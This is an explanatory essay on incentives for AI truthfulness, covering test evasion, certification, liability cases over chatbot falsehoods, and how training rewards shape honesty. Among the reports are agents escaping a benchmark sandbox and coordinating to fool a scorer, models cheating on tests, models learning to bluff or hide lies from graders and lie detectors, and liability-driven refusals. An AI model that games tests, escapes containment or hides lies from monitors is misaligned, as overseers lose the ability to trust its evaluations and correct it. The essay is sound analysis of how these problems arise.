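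A model that behaved better whenever it recognized a test would get a rating it didn't deserve. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, using software that detected emissions tests and cut exhaust fumes only during them. Suppose a model gives false answers to 2 percent of test questions and 10 percent of real ones. Asking ten thousand more test questions would measure the 2 percent very precisely but wouldn't help testers discover the 10 percent. Testers could use samples of real conversations instead, but those raise privacy problems and don't come with correct answers to check against.

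An agent can also attack the test. According to Faisal, in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their closed environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. People noticed because the agents broke into another company. If the agents had found a quieter way to fool the scorer, they might simply have received a better rating.

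### Certifying that a model is truthful

Buyers of credence goods often rely on someone else's inspection, as patients do when they choose a licensed doctor. Akerlof lists licensing, guarantees, brand names and chains among the institutions that make up for what buyers can't see.

Evans and colleagues proposed something similar for AI in *Truthful AI*. One kind of body would certify systems that met a standard of truthfulness in tests before release, and another would rule on complaints about particular statements afterwards. Since no system could avoid every error, they suggested penalizing "negligent falsehoods", false statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as too likely to be false. Under this standard, a model could get an obscure date wrong without penalty, but not something that comparable models reliably get right.

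Certifying a model can cost little per user. To be 95 percent sure that a model is wrong less than one percent of the time on a given kind of question, a tester needs to see it answer about 300 such questions in a row without an error. If checking each answer takes $50 of an expert's time, the test costs $15,000. A customer with one question about a skin mole would not pay that, but the result is useful to everyone who asks the model about moles.

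A minimum standard also makes honesty easier to sustain above the minimum. In Shapiro's model, a firm's temptation to cheat depends on the gap between the cost of a good product and the cost of the worst one it can get away with selling. If a standard ruled out the worst skimping, so that a developer could save only 1 per period instead of 4, the premium needed when customers take ten periods to notice would fall from 2.5 to about 0.6. Shapiro points out that standards also remove products that some people would have bought. For example, a novelist looking for plot ideas may not need a certified model or want to pay for one.

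Government institutes and private companies test models and publish some of the results, but nobody seems to have set up the certificate that Evans and colleagues had in mind, with a stated standard of truthfulness that a model can fail. Companies can get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, but it covers how an organization manages its AI systems, so a certified company could still sell a chatbot that gets returns policies wrong.

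Published scores have some advantages over a certificate. They show how far apart two models are, whereas a certificate shows only that a model passed, which gives its developer no reason to do better than the standard requires. Scores are also easier to update. A certificate applies to one model version and would need renewing whenever the developer changed the weights, which may happen every few months. It would also become misleading if a shop added an outdated returns page, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

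Raters and certifiers also need a reason to be honest. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but Faisal notes that it also sells private tests to AI developers. A tester in that position might hesitate to publish poor results for a good client. But it would lose credibility if another tester showed that its results were too favorable, so buyers are safer when several testers cover the same models.

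Certifying a model's truthfulness is more delicate than certifying a car's brakes. Akerlof warned that institutions that vouch for quality tend to concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own". Evans and colleagues worried that governments or companies could use a truthfulness standard to impose their own view of disputed questions. A certifier could avoid much of this risk by testing only questions with settled answers, such as drug doses and election dates. But its certificate would then be least informative about politics, where people are most likely to suspect a model of misleading them.

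### Whether customers leave

A bad rating acts as a sanction only if it loses the developer money. There seems to be no published evidence that customers leave less truthful models for more truthful ones when the two are otherwise similar. The best evidence would be sales or usage figures from before and after a rating appeared, for models whose price and ability stayed the same. Developers have such figures but rarely publish them in enough detail.

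Some recent ratings could serve as natural experiments in how buyers respond to untruthful models. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on most of Gray Swan's runs. It is too early to know how the Gray Swan result will affect Gemini 3.8 Flash's sales, because Gray Swan launched its tracker only this month. Even a clear fall in sales would be hard to interpret, because better models come out so often that customers have other reasons to switch.

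Developers seem to care about these numbers. The figure fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis found that this didn't reduce accuracy. OpenAI may have expected customers to reward the change, or its staff may have thought that a model shouldn't make things up. As with the shop assistant who says "fourteen days", we can't tell the motive from the result.

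Business customers are the most likely to punish an untruthful model. A shop can collect a few hundred of its customers' questions about returns, to which it knows the answers, and test several models on them in a day. Switching models may then take its programmers very little work. But if the shop switches, the old model's developer sees only that a customer has left, and may well assume the price was too high.

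## Legal penalties for false statements, and who pays when a model makes them

A customer who loses money because of a chatbot's wrong answer can sue as well as switch to another shop, and a court can make a company pay whether or not it cares about its reputation. But the law penalizes fewer false statements than people might expect, and many of its rules depend on what the speaker knew.

### Which false statements are illegal

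In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a board member of a California water district, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under a federal law against false claims to military medals, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in 2012. In the leading opinion, Justice Anthony Kennedy warned that if the government could punish this lie, it could go on to list other subjects on which false statements were crimes.

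In the United States and other common-law countries, most lies are legal. The main exceptions are lies that corrupt a trial, cheat someone out of money or damage someone's reputation, though the details vary by country.

| | What the speaker must have known or intended | What harm the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury | Knew that the sworn statement was false | None, but the statement must matter to the case |
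| Fraud | Knew it was false or didn't care, and meant the listener to act on it | The listener relied on it and lost something |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Failed to take reasonable care, even if he believed it | The listener relied on it and lost something |
| Defamation | In England and Canada, usually nothing. In the US, carelessness, or for public figures "actual malice": knowing it was false or recklessly ignoring the risk | Damage to somebody's reputation, which courts sometimes presume |
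| Deceptive trade practices | Usually nothing | The statement could mislead customers about something important to them |

Perjury and fraud laws penalize dishonesty, while the other three can also penalize honest mistakes. Perjury law doesn't cover every dishonest answer. A lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston, who was under oath, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston truthfully replied that his company had had one, but didn't mention that he had had one too. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction in 1973 because his answer was literally true.

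A shop assistant who says "sixty days" to close a sale, knowing that the limit is fourteen, has probably committed fraud. If he misremembered, the shop may still be liable for negligent misrepresentation or under consumer protection law. The neighbor who passes on the wrong date probably owes the woman nothing.

### When a penalty deters

A speaker who cares only about money will be deterred from lying if

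chance of paying the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the lie.

Suppose the shop earns an extra $20 from each customer who buys a heater only because of the false "sixty days". If one in a hundred of these customers goes to court and wins back her $80, the expected penalty is 80 cents per customer, and the shop still gains $19.20. The penalty would deter the lie only if more than a quarter of these customers sued, or if it exceeded $2,000 with one in a hundred suing.

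With honest mistakes, the company gains what it saves by being careless. Suppose a developer could spend $50,000 on checks that would prevent 10,000 wrong answers, each costing a user $20. The checks would prevent $200,000 of harm. But if only one victim in a hundred sues and wins, the checks would save the developer just $2,000 in damages, so it has no financial reason to pay for them.

Compensation alone deters too little when some victims don't sue. Class actions help by combining many small claims, punitive damages help by raising the penalty, and a public enforcer can act even when no victim sues.

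### An airline's chatbot and a radio host

The best-known case about a chatbot is much like the heater story. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which was that nobody could apply after traveling.

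In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over what its chatbot told a customer. Air Canada had denied responsibility for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected that idea and saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the airline's website more than another. It awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

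The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and given the date, the chatbot may not have run on a large language model. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. The airline offered the chatbot to customers and knew its own policy, so the tribunal could judge whether the airline had been careful without considering what the chatbot knew.

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) concerned a false statement that a general-purpose chatbot made about someone who wasn't using it. Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. It replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused in the suit of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The real suit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found this out and published nothing, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court.

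The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that Riehl couldn't reasonably have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him about errors and he could check the answer himself. Walters, whom the court considered a public figure, had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew or suspected that this answer would be false. He also hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless, since it had worked to reduce errors and he couldn't say what a reasonable developer would have done differently. He admitted he had lost nothing.

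A claim that showed no loss was always likely to fail, so the result doesn't show that developers are safe from such suits. The court's reasoning about carelessness could matter more in later cases. If courts judge a developer by what its competitors do, an error that every model makes won't count as negligence.

### Google's summaries in the German courts

Google's AI Overviews are short, model-written answers that appear above the ordinary search results. In January 2026 somebody searched for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview answered yes, stating that the shop was known for dubious business practices and linking it to companies that trick people into subscriptions. The publisher had no connection with those companies. The overview's first source was a law firm's article that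 didn't mention the publisher.

On May 28, the regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of these claims (LG München I, 2026). Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or, failing that, detention for Google's managers. Google's parent company takes in more than €250,000 in revenue every minute, but fines for repeated violations could add up.

German courts have long treated search engines leniently, because an engine that only links to other people's pages can't be expected to check them all. But the Munich court treated the AI Overview as Google's own statement, because the model had organized the answer in its own words, the answer included claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, and only Google could influence how the model worked. The court added that the publisher would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never made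 the false claims.

Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that a speaker is still liable for a false statement even if listeners could have discovered the truth. It also said the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every answer.

The publisher won only part of its case. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that the court refused to ban a claim that the publisher worked with a debt collector, because the claim wasn't damaging enough to require Google to prove it and the publisher hadn't disproved it. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on June 12 that Google would appeal.

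Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case. AI Overviews had recommended cheap imitations of a company's perfumes and linked to the sellers. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, says the Berlin court didn't regard this as Google's own use of the trademarks. Google doesn't sell perfume, and the overviews stayed close to the search results, with a link for each statement. The rulings don't conflict, because trademark law and the law on reputation apply different tests. But together they suggest that an AI summary carries more legal risk for the company that provides it the further it departs from its sources.

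### Starbuck's suit in Delaware

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, sued Google in October 2025 over statements by its Bard chatbot and later AI tools. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he alleges that Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault, offered arguments for executing him and linked him to a white supremacist.

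On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge asks only whether the claims could succeed if the facts Starbuck alleges are true, not whether they are true. Adams said ordinary defamation precedents were enough to answer that question, and she left the new questions about AI for later.

One of those questions is what Starbuck can use as evidence. He says, based on the chatbot's own output, that Google deliberately biased its model against him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses using such output to prove actual malice. Adams called the theory sensational but wouldn't reject it before the two sides exchanged evidence, because she couldn't rule out that Google's AI can "review and understand its own programming".

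That seems to trust the chatbot's output too much. A model that generates false accusations of crimes can also generate a false confession by its maker, especially if a user presses for one. Google's training records and internal emails would be much better evidence, and Starbuck may now be able to ask for them.

### The states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Florida had already sued in June. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built protections for young users that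 many competitors lack.

The states are suing under consumer protection laws, according to WGAU's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Suing under these laws avoids much of the difficulty in *Walters*. The Arizona Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* that its suit is about the safety of ChatGPT. People at OpenAI wrote the company's public statements about safety, so a court can ask what those people knew. Arizona's law also doesn't require the state to show that anybody was misled.

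The possible penalties are also much larger. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. A state can sue on behalf of millions of people who would never file their own claims, which makes a penalty both more likely and larger.

But in these suits the states mainly seek to penalize OpenAI for what it said about ChatGPT and how it designed it. If they win, developers will have good reason to describe their chatbots more carefully and make them less dangerous, but less reason to correct mistakes that look harmless, such as a wrong answer about a returns policy.

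### Fault when nobody chose the words

If a newspaper falsely reports that a mayor took bribes, a court can read the reporter's emails for evidence of what she believed. But no employee sees most of a chatbot's sentences before the user does. A court could in principle look for knowledge inside the model, since researchers have found internal states that track whether a statement is true. Even if a model represented a statement as false, though, treating that as the company's knowledge would be a new step. Courts have instead looked at what the company did.

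Courts can examine whether anyone had told the company about the falsehood. The Munich publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on February 2, and Google answered that it couldn't process the complaint at that email address. The lawyers sent it again through Google's online form. On February 10 the search still produced a similar overview, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The court didn't decide whether Google had any duty to check the overview before a complaint, because Google clearly had that duty after these messages.

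Notice gives people at a company knowledge they didn't have when the model wrote the sentence. But it helps only with falsehoods somebody discovers and reports, and a model can repeat a deleted claim in new words. Google told the Munich court that it had changed its system and the texts no longer appeared, but the court still thought they might come back.

A model's design can also substitute for knowledge of a specific falsehood. People choose which data to train on, which answers to reward and whether the model should decline when it is unsure. A plaintiff can argue that they should have foreseen the kind of falsehood that resulted, even if nobody could have predicted the exact sentence. Both Starbuck and the states make arguments about design, though Starbuck's claim that Google meant to harm him is much harder to prove than a claim that OpenAI rewarded agreeable answers.

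Disclaimers help the company, but to varying degrees. The court in *Walters* gave the warnings a great deal of weight. In Munich, the court was largely unpersuaded by Google's argument that everybody knows AI makes mistakes, partly because the overview itself contained no warning. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, compared developers' disclaimers with their advertising. Google introduced Bard as a "creative and helpful collaborator" and also warned that it might give inaccurate answers.

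A standard warning appears with both true and false answers, so it doesn't help readers decide which to doubt. If it also protects the developer from lawsuits, it is a far cheaper way to avoid liability than making the model more accurate. A warning that appeared only when the model's confidence was low would be more useful, and courts could encourage such warnings by giving less weight to standard ones.

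Having no human author can also hurt the company's case. German law protects even badly founded opinions, but PPC Land reports that the Munich court gave Google's interest in free expression less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and didn't express anyone's belief. In the United States, having no human author can help the company, because a public figure who sues over a chatbot's statement may be unable to show malice if nobody believed or disbelieved it.

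### A duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues think these laws overlook the most important harm. They use the term "careless speech" for answers that sound confident and helpful but contain small errors, misleading references or one-sided information. Unlike a false claim that someone committed a crime, a slightly wrong summary of a scientific debate has no obvious victim, but millions of such summaries could gradually make public knowledge less accurate and less varied.

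They looked for existing duties to tell the truth in EU law and found few. These mostly bind particular professions, sectors or state institutions, and are often vague. The most promising precedent they found was a 2013 German ruling that held Google responsible for defamatory autocomplete suggestions, but generally required it to act only after it learned of a problem. The Munich court has since said that AI Overviews go well beyond autocomplete, because they answer a question instead of suggesting one.

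Wachter and colleagues propose a new legal duty for developers to reduce careless speech. Developers would have to make their models more truthful and draw on a wider, more representative range of sources, and the public would have some say in how they did this. The duty would resemble a food company's duty to keep its factory clean, which an inspector can enforce before anyone gets sick, rather than make developers pay for each false sentence.

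Their argument relies partly on describing language models as "incidental truth tellers" that are right only by accident. This fits current models less well than those of 2024, because developers now train them much more on answers that a program can check. But some questions still have no checkable answer, and on those, careless speech would be hardest to notice and a regulator would have the most trouble determining the truth. A duty to test models and publish the results would be easier to enforce than a duty to be right.

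### The EU's new product liability rules

From December 9, 2026, EU countries must apply a new directive on defective products to products that go on the market after that date. It makes clear that software, including AI systems, counts as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link in some cases where the technology makes it too difficult to prove. Manufacturers can't use a contract to escape liability.

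The directive imposes strict liability only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that people don't use for work. Only individuals can claim, so it wouldn't help the Munich publisher, which is a company. It also wouldn't help Walters, who complained about his reputation, or the woman who can't return her heater, who has lost only money. All three would have to rely on other laws.

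The directive could cover some false medical advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida man who says ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He is suing in California, where the directive doesn't apply, but a European making the same claim could point to a physical injury.

She would still have to argue that the chatbot was defective, which may be difficult because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. The EU's highest court had already held in 2021 that bad advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to treat aching joints by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction.

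Like the newspaper column, a chatbot's answer is information. But a chatbot is made to write answers, so a dangerous answer could also count as a malfunction, like a medical device calculating the wrong dose. The courts haven't settled this. Either way, the directive doesn't cover a false statement that injures nobody and damages nothing.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over AI under national fault rules, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

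### What companies do to avoid liability

Liability works best when a falsehood seriously harms someone who can prove it. The Munich publisher knew what the overview said, could save a copy and had enough at stake to hire lawyers. After the complaint, Google's overviews began to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of a similar name. The complaint therefore seems to have made at least one answer more accurate, though only for searches about the publisher.

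Legal liability works much less well when many people each suffer a small harm. If a model gives a million people bad advice that costs each of them $5, the total harm is $5 million, but hardly any of them will notice, and none will hire a lawyer over $5. A developer that considered only its legal risk would first work on preventing false accusations against rich people, and might never get to fixing the bad advice.

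Companies can also avoid liability by limiting what their models write. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. OpenAI had probably blocked his name to prevent another false accusation. If so, the block also prevented ChatGPT from telling people that Hood had in fact helped expose the bribery.

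Suppose a developer earns one cent per answer, and one answer in 10,000 leads to a successful claim for $1,000. The expected liability is ten cents per answer, so the developer does better to decline the question, even though 9,999 of the answers would have caused no claim. Declining may well be best for some questions, such as whether a named person is a sex offender. But people who get no answer to other questions, such as whether two drugs are safe to take together, may also be harmed, and they can't sue the developer for failing to warn them.

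The German rulings may encourage a more useful form of caution, because a company can reduce its risk by keeping summaries close to their sources and linking every claim. This also makes the summaries easier to check, but a summary that accurately repeats a false page still gives readers false information.

### The dispute over strict responsibility

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the Munich ruling and want companies to be as responsible for their AI systems as they are for their staff. They note that newspapers are responsible for the words they choose to print, unlike phone companies, which only carry other people's words. Since 1996, US law has protected websites from liability for what their users post, but an AI summary rewrites its sources, which Schneier and Sanders see as more like what a newspaper does.

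Their main argument is that if a company had to pay for a human employee's false statements but not for a chatbot's, it would have an incentive to replace the employee even when the chatbot was less accurate. The company could also choose to honor the chatbot's promises only when that suited it.

Schneier and Sanders estimate that Google's overviews could produce 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of 10 percent and five trillion searches a year. That is too high because not every search produces an overview, but the true number would still be very large. They accept that liability could make some AI products unprofitable, and say they are "OK with this outcome".

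Treating chatbots like employees wouldn't make companies liable for every error, though. To make an American newspaper pay for a reporter's mistake, the person suing must usually show that the reporter was at least careless and that the mistake harmed the person suing. A rule that made companies pay for every false statement by a chatbot would be stricter than the rule for people, and could give companies a reason to keep using people who made more mistakes than the chatbot.

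Strict liability could also remove answers that do more good than harm. Suppose each answer is worth $1 to the user and earns the developer one cent in advertising, and one answer in a thousand does $100 of harm. The average harm is ten cents per answer, so people are better off with the answers. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose nine cents per answer on average. It could start charging users, but those who couldn't pay would lose the service. Google argued more broadly in Munich that liability would make AI search impossible, and the court said Google had offered no evidence.

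American courts have another reason for caution. The actual malice rule exists because people who debate public affairs will sometimes get facts wrong, and the Supreme Court feared that they would keep quiet if every error could lead to a lawsuit. A chatbot's developer may have the same fear and limit what the chatbot tells users about politicians.

It seems reasonable for liability to depend on the kind of false statement. A shop can check what its chatbot says about its returns policy, and it profits from the sales, so there is a strong case for making it honor a sixty-day return period that the chatbot stated by mistake, without any proof of carelessness. For general questions, a duty to take reasonable care and correct reported errors would leave developers freer to let their models answer. It would be hard, though, to define reasonable care before the whole industry settles on too little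 of it.

### Companies run by AI

If it is hard to find a person at fault, the law could make the AI system itself pay. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" that would be responsible for damage they caused. The EU did not adopt this idea, but Delaware is now considering a related one.

*Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" that could sign contracts, own property and be sued. An AI agent would manage it under state regulators' supervision. Delaware officials announced the plan in July. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that as of November 19 the plan was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the state legislature. *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026) reports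 that the chairman of the House Oversight Committee wrote to the governor on October 26 asking for documents about the plan.

Quinn mentions a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna already sets prices and hires staff. Suppose such a shop became one of Delaware's new companies, and its agent wrongly told a customer that she had sixty days to return a heater. She could sue the company without having to work out whether the developer, the owner or the agent was to blame.

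It might not deter much, however. A company can't pay more than it has, so the penalty in the deterrence condition can't exceed its assets. If a shop has $50,000 and a 10 percent chance of losing a lawsuit, the expected penalty is at most $5,000, however much harm it does. A false statement that earns $20,000 would still be profitable, particularly if the owners can withdraw the money before anybody sues. Ordinary companies with few assets create the same problem, but courts can sometimes hold their managers personally liable, whereas an AI manager has no savings to take and can't go to prison.

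For a lawsuit to deter false statements, the agent would also have to respond to the threat of one. Its owners could instruct it to avoid legal losses, and it might do so well, but the owners would be the ones at risk of losing money. If the agent ignored the risk, suing the company would compensate the customer without making the agent's next answer more accurate.

Quinn reports that the draft would also exempt many of the records these companies give regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law. Customers, journalists and other companies would then find it harder to learn that an AI-run shop had misled people. Requiring the companies to carry insurance or leave a deposit would deal with the lack of assets, but an insurer would need those records to set a fair price.

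## Is a training update a punishment for lying?

If a customer wins a lawsuit over a chatbot's false answer, the company loses money, but the model stays the same until somebody retrains it. A training update changes the model itself, so an update after a dishonest answer can seem like a punishment for lying.

### From a low score to a different answer

Suppose a developer wants its model to stop inventing returns policies. The developer asks the model about a shop whose policy the model doesn't know, and has it answer eight times. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. In six, it says it doesn't know, and in two it states "sixty days" as fact.

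A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, then scores the answers. It gives each admission 1 point, and it marks each answer of "sixty days" as dishonest and gives it −1.

Next, the training program compares each score with a baseline. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses a common method called GRPO, in which the baseline is the group's average score. Here the average is 0.5, so each admission is 0.5 above it and each "sixty days" answer is 1.5 below it.

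Finally, the program adjusts the weights. For each answer, the change is

Δw = η(R − b)∇log π(y | x).

Here w stands for the weights, R for the answer's score and b for the baseline. The probability that the model gives answer y to question x is π(y | x), and ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that probability fastest. The small number η sets the size of the step. The weights move in that direction if the answer scored above the baseline, which makes the answer more likely, and in the opposite direction if it scored below, which makes it less likely. One update might reduce the chance of "sixty days" from 25 percent to 24, so the program repeats the update many times.

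Because only the difference from the baseline matters, a score of −1 can make an answer more likely if the rest of the group did worse. If all eight answers had been the same lie, each would have scored the average, and the model wouldn't have changed. This method therefore can't correct a model that always lies, although a person who always lies is easy to punish. Bottman and Oblomkov show that when there are two possible answers, the average push toward honesty is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the chance that the model answers honestly. For the same difference in score, the push is about 25 times stronger when half of the answers are honest than when one in a hundred is.

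### What an update shares with a punishment

A court convicts someone of a particular wrong, whereas a low score in training is often less specific because one number may cover accuracy, helpfulness, style and safety. An honest mistake can also receive the same low score as a lie.

The penalty also falls on the whole answer, including any honest parts. Suppose a model gets a puzzle wrong and then admits that its solution failed. If the grader scores only the solution, training makes the admission less likely along with the mistake. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found that the training signal worked against admissions in all 517 relevant groups of answers. When they shielded admissions from it in a small trial, the admission rate rose by 19 percentage points on average.

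Punishment also requires a wrongdoer who is still around. A training update more or less meets this requirement, because it changes the weights only slightly, and people also change a little after a punishment. The requirement isn't met in the case of the woman with the heater, because her complaint could change only a later version of the model.

A fine is bad for the person who pays it. But the training program uses the score only to calculate the change in the weights, and doesn't give it to the model as input. Whether that change could be bad for a model depends on whether models have interests, which philosophers dispute. Change isn't in itself a loss, though, and a course on returns policies can change how a shop assistant works without being a punishment.

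A penalty deters people because they foresee it, whereas a training update would work even on a network that represented nothing about graders or training. However, some models seem to anticipate what a grader will reward, which makes their training more like deterrence.

A judge who convicts a perjurer also condemns him, so everyone in court learns that he did wrong, but a training update conveys no such disapproval. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) define a sanction as anything people say or do that conveys social approval or disapproval, whether or not the target loses anything, so they distinguish sanctions from reinforcement and punishment. For example, a shop assistant who hears that the manager dismissed a colleague for lying can learn the rule against lying without losing anything himself.

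On this view, a model can learn norms from sanctions that people impose on one another. Leibo and colleagues call an actor sensitive to a sanction if remembering that an action met with disapproval makes the actor less likely to do something similar. A model would meet this definition if reading about the dismissed colleague made it less likely to write "sixty days". It could do so without any change to its weights and, like the thermometer with the feedback button, without having anything to lose.

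Leibo and colleagues suggest that models could keep learning in this way from complaints, dislike buttons and the past decisions of forum moderators. But people may teach them the wrong norms, as when users of Tay, an early chatbot, organized to make it produce offensive messages. Leibo and colleagues therefore recommend checking whose disapproval to trust, and testing a new norm before a model acts on it.

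### Selection and habit

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, describes training as a form of natural selection. Behaviors vary, they earn different rewards, and the better rewarded ones become more common. For a single kind of task, Hochberg writes this as

dy/dt = s·y(u − ū),

where y is how often the model takes an action, u is what the action pays, ū is the average payoff and s is the speed of learning. As in GRPO, an action spreads when it does better than average.

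Hochberg also points out where the analogy fails. A model has no genes and doesn't reproduce. Mutations arise without regard to whether they will help, while training moves the weights toward a higher reward. Because all of a model's behaviors depend on the same weights, selecting for one can change others.

A training update can also be compared to habit. A shop assistant who has said "fourteen days" a thousand times no longer weighs his commission against the risk of a complaint. Similarly, an update can make an answer more probable without giving the model a reason to prefer it.

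These descriptions lead to different predictions. If a model is honest because it expects a low score for lying, it should lie more when it believes nobody is scoring. A habit of honesty should continue even then, though it might not extend to unfamiliar situations. Selection favors whatever scores well, so lying should become more common if the grader misses enough lies.

### Lies that the grader misses

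Suppose a convincing falsehood earns 1 point when the grader misses it and −1 when the grader catches it, while admitting ignorance earns 0.2. If the grader catches a share q of falsehoods, a falsehood earns 1 − 2q on average.

| Share of falsehoods caught | Average score for a falsehood | Score for admitting ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Lying scores better on average than honesty whenever the grader catches fewer than 40 percent of falsehoods. A person deciding whether to risk a lawsuit weighs similar odds, but in training nobody has to calculate them in advance. The model gives many answers, and the ones that score better become more common.

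The developer could lower the threshold to 20 percent by tripling the penalty or by raising the reward for admitting ignorance to 0.6, but both remedies have drawbacks. If the grader wrongly marks one true answer in ten as false, a penalty as high as 9 would make it better for the model to decline even when it knows the answer. If the grader catches every error and admitting ignorance earns 0.6, a model that is 70 percent sure of an answer would do better to decline.

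Bottman and Oblomkov tested a threshold of this kind. In one task, a small model had to label a computer program correct or buggy. The label "correct" always earned b points because the grader didn't check it, so the model could bluff by calling a buggy program correct. The label "buggy" earned r points, but only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. If the model had a chance p of finding such an input, an honest attempt earned pr points on average. When p is three-quarters, r has to be at least a third larger than b for an honest attempt to earn as much as the bluff.

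They also used math problems and logic puzzles with similar rewards. In all seven sets of experiments, no run in which pr was greater than b ended with the model nearly always bluffing. Most runs in which pr was less than b did, but some just below that threshold recovered because practice made honest attempts succeed more often. When the researchers instead rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same average rate, practice no longer helped, and every run below the threshold ended with the model nearly always bluffing.

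Before training, the researchers fitted a simple test that read the right answer from a model's internal activity. After training, the test still worked on the models that had collapsed on the easier logic puzzles, which makes their false answers look more like lies than mistakes.

Rewarding the honest answer too much also caused errors. When an honest attempt earned three times the reward of a bluff on average, two models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy. Starting with a high reward for honesty and then cutting it worked better. On harder puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67 percent honest in three runs. Models trained at the same final reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15 percent, and none had recovered beyond 47 percent by the end.

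In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models on part of a set of 65,000 invented exchanges that each offered a truthful answer and a lie. In one, a finance chief asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app that has just recommended unsuitable material to children. A detector checked the original model's internal activity for signs of lying. A lie earned 2 points if the detector missed it and −1 if it was caught, and the truth earned 1.

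In some conditions, the trained models deceived in more than 85 percent of their answers. They became honest when the detector caught enough lies, or when a strong enough extra penalty kept them close to an honest starting model. Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers, instead of trying out their own, deceived less than 25 percent of the time at realistic detection rates. Training against an imperfect grader can therefore teach a model to hide its lies rather than to stop lying.

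### Honesty that depends on the grader

As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what the developer intends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the two by changing what models believe about the grader.

Researchers took checkpoints (saved stages of a model in training) from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the documents had described only the grader, a model might have assumed that OpenAI wanted the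 same thing.

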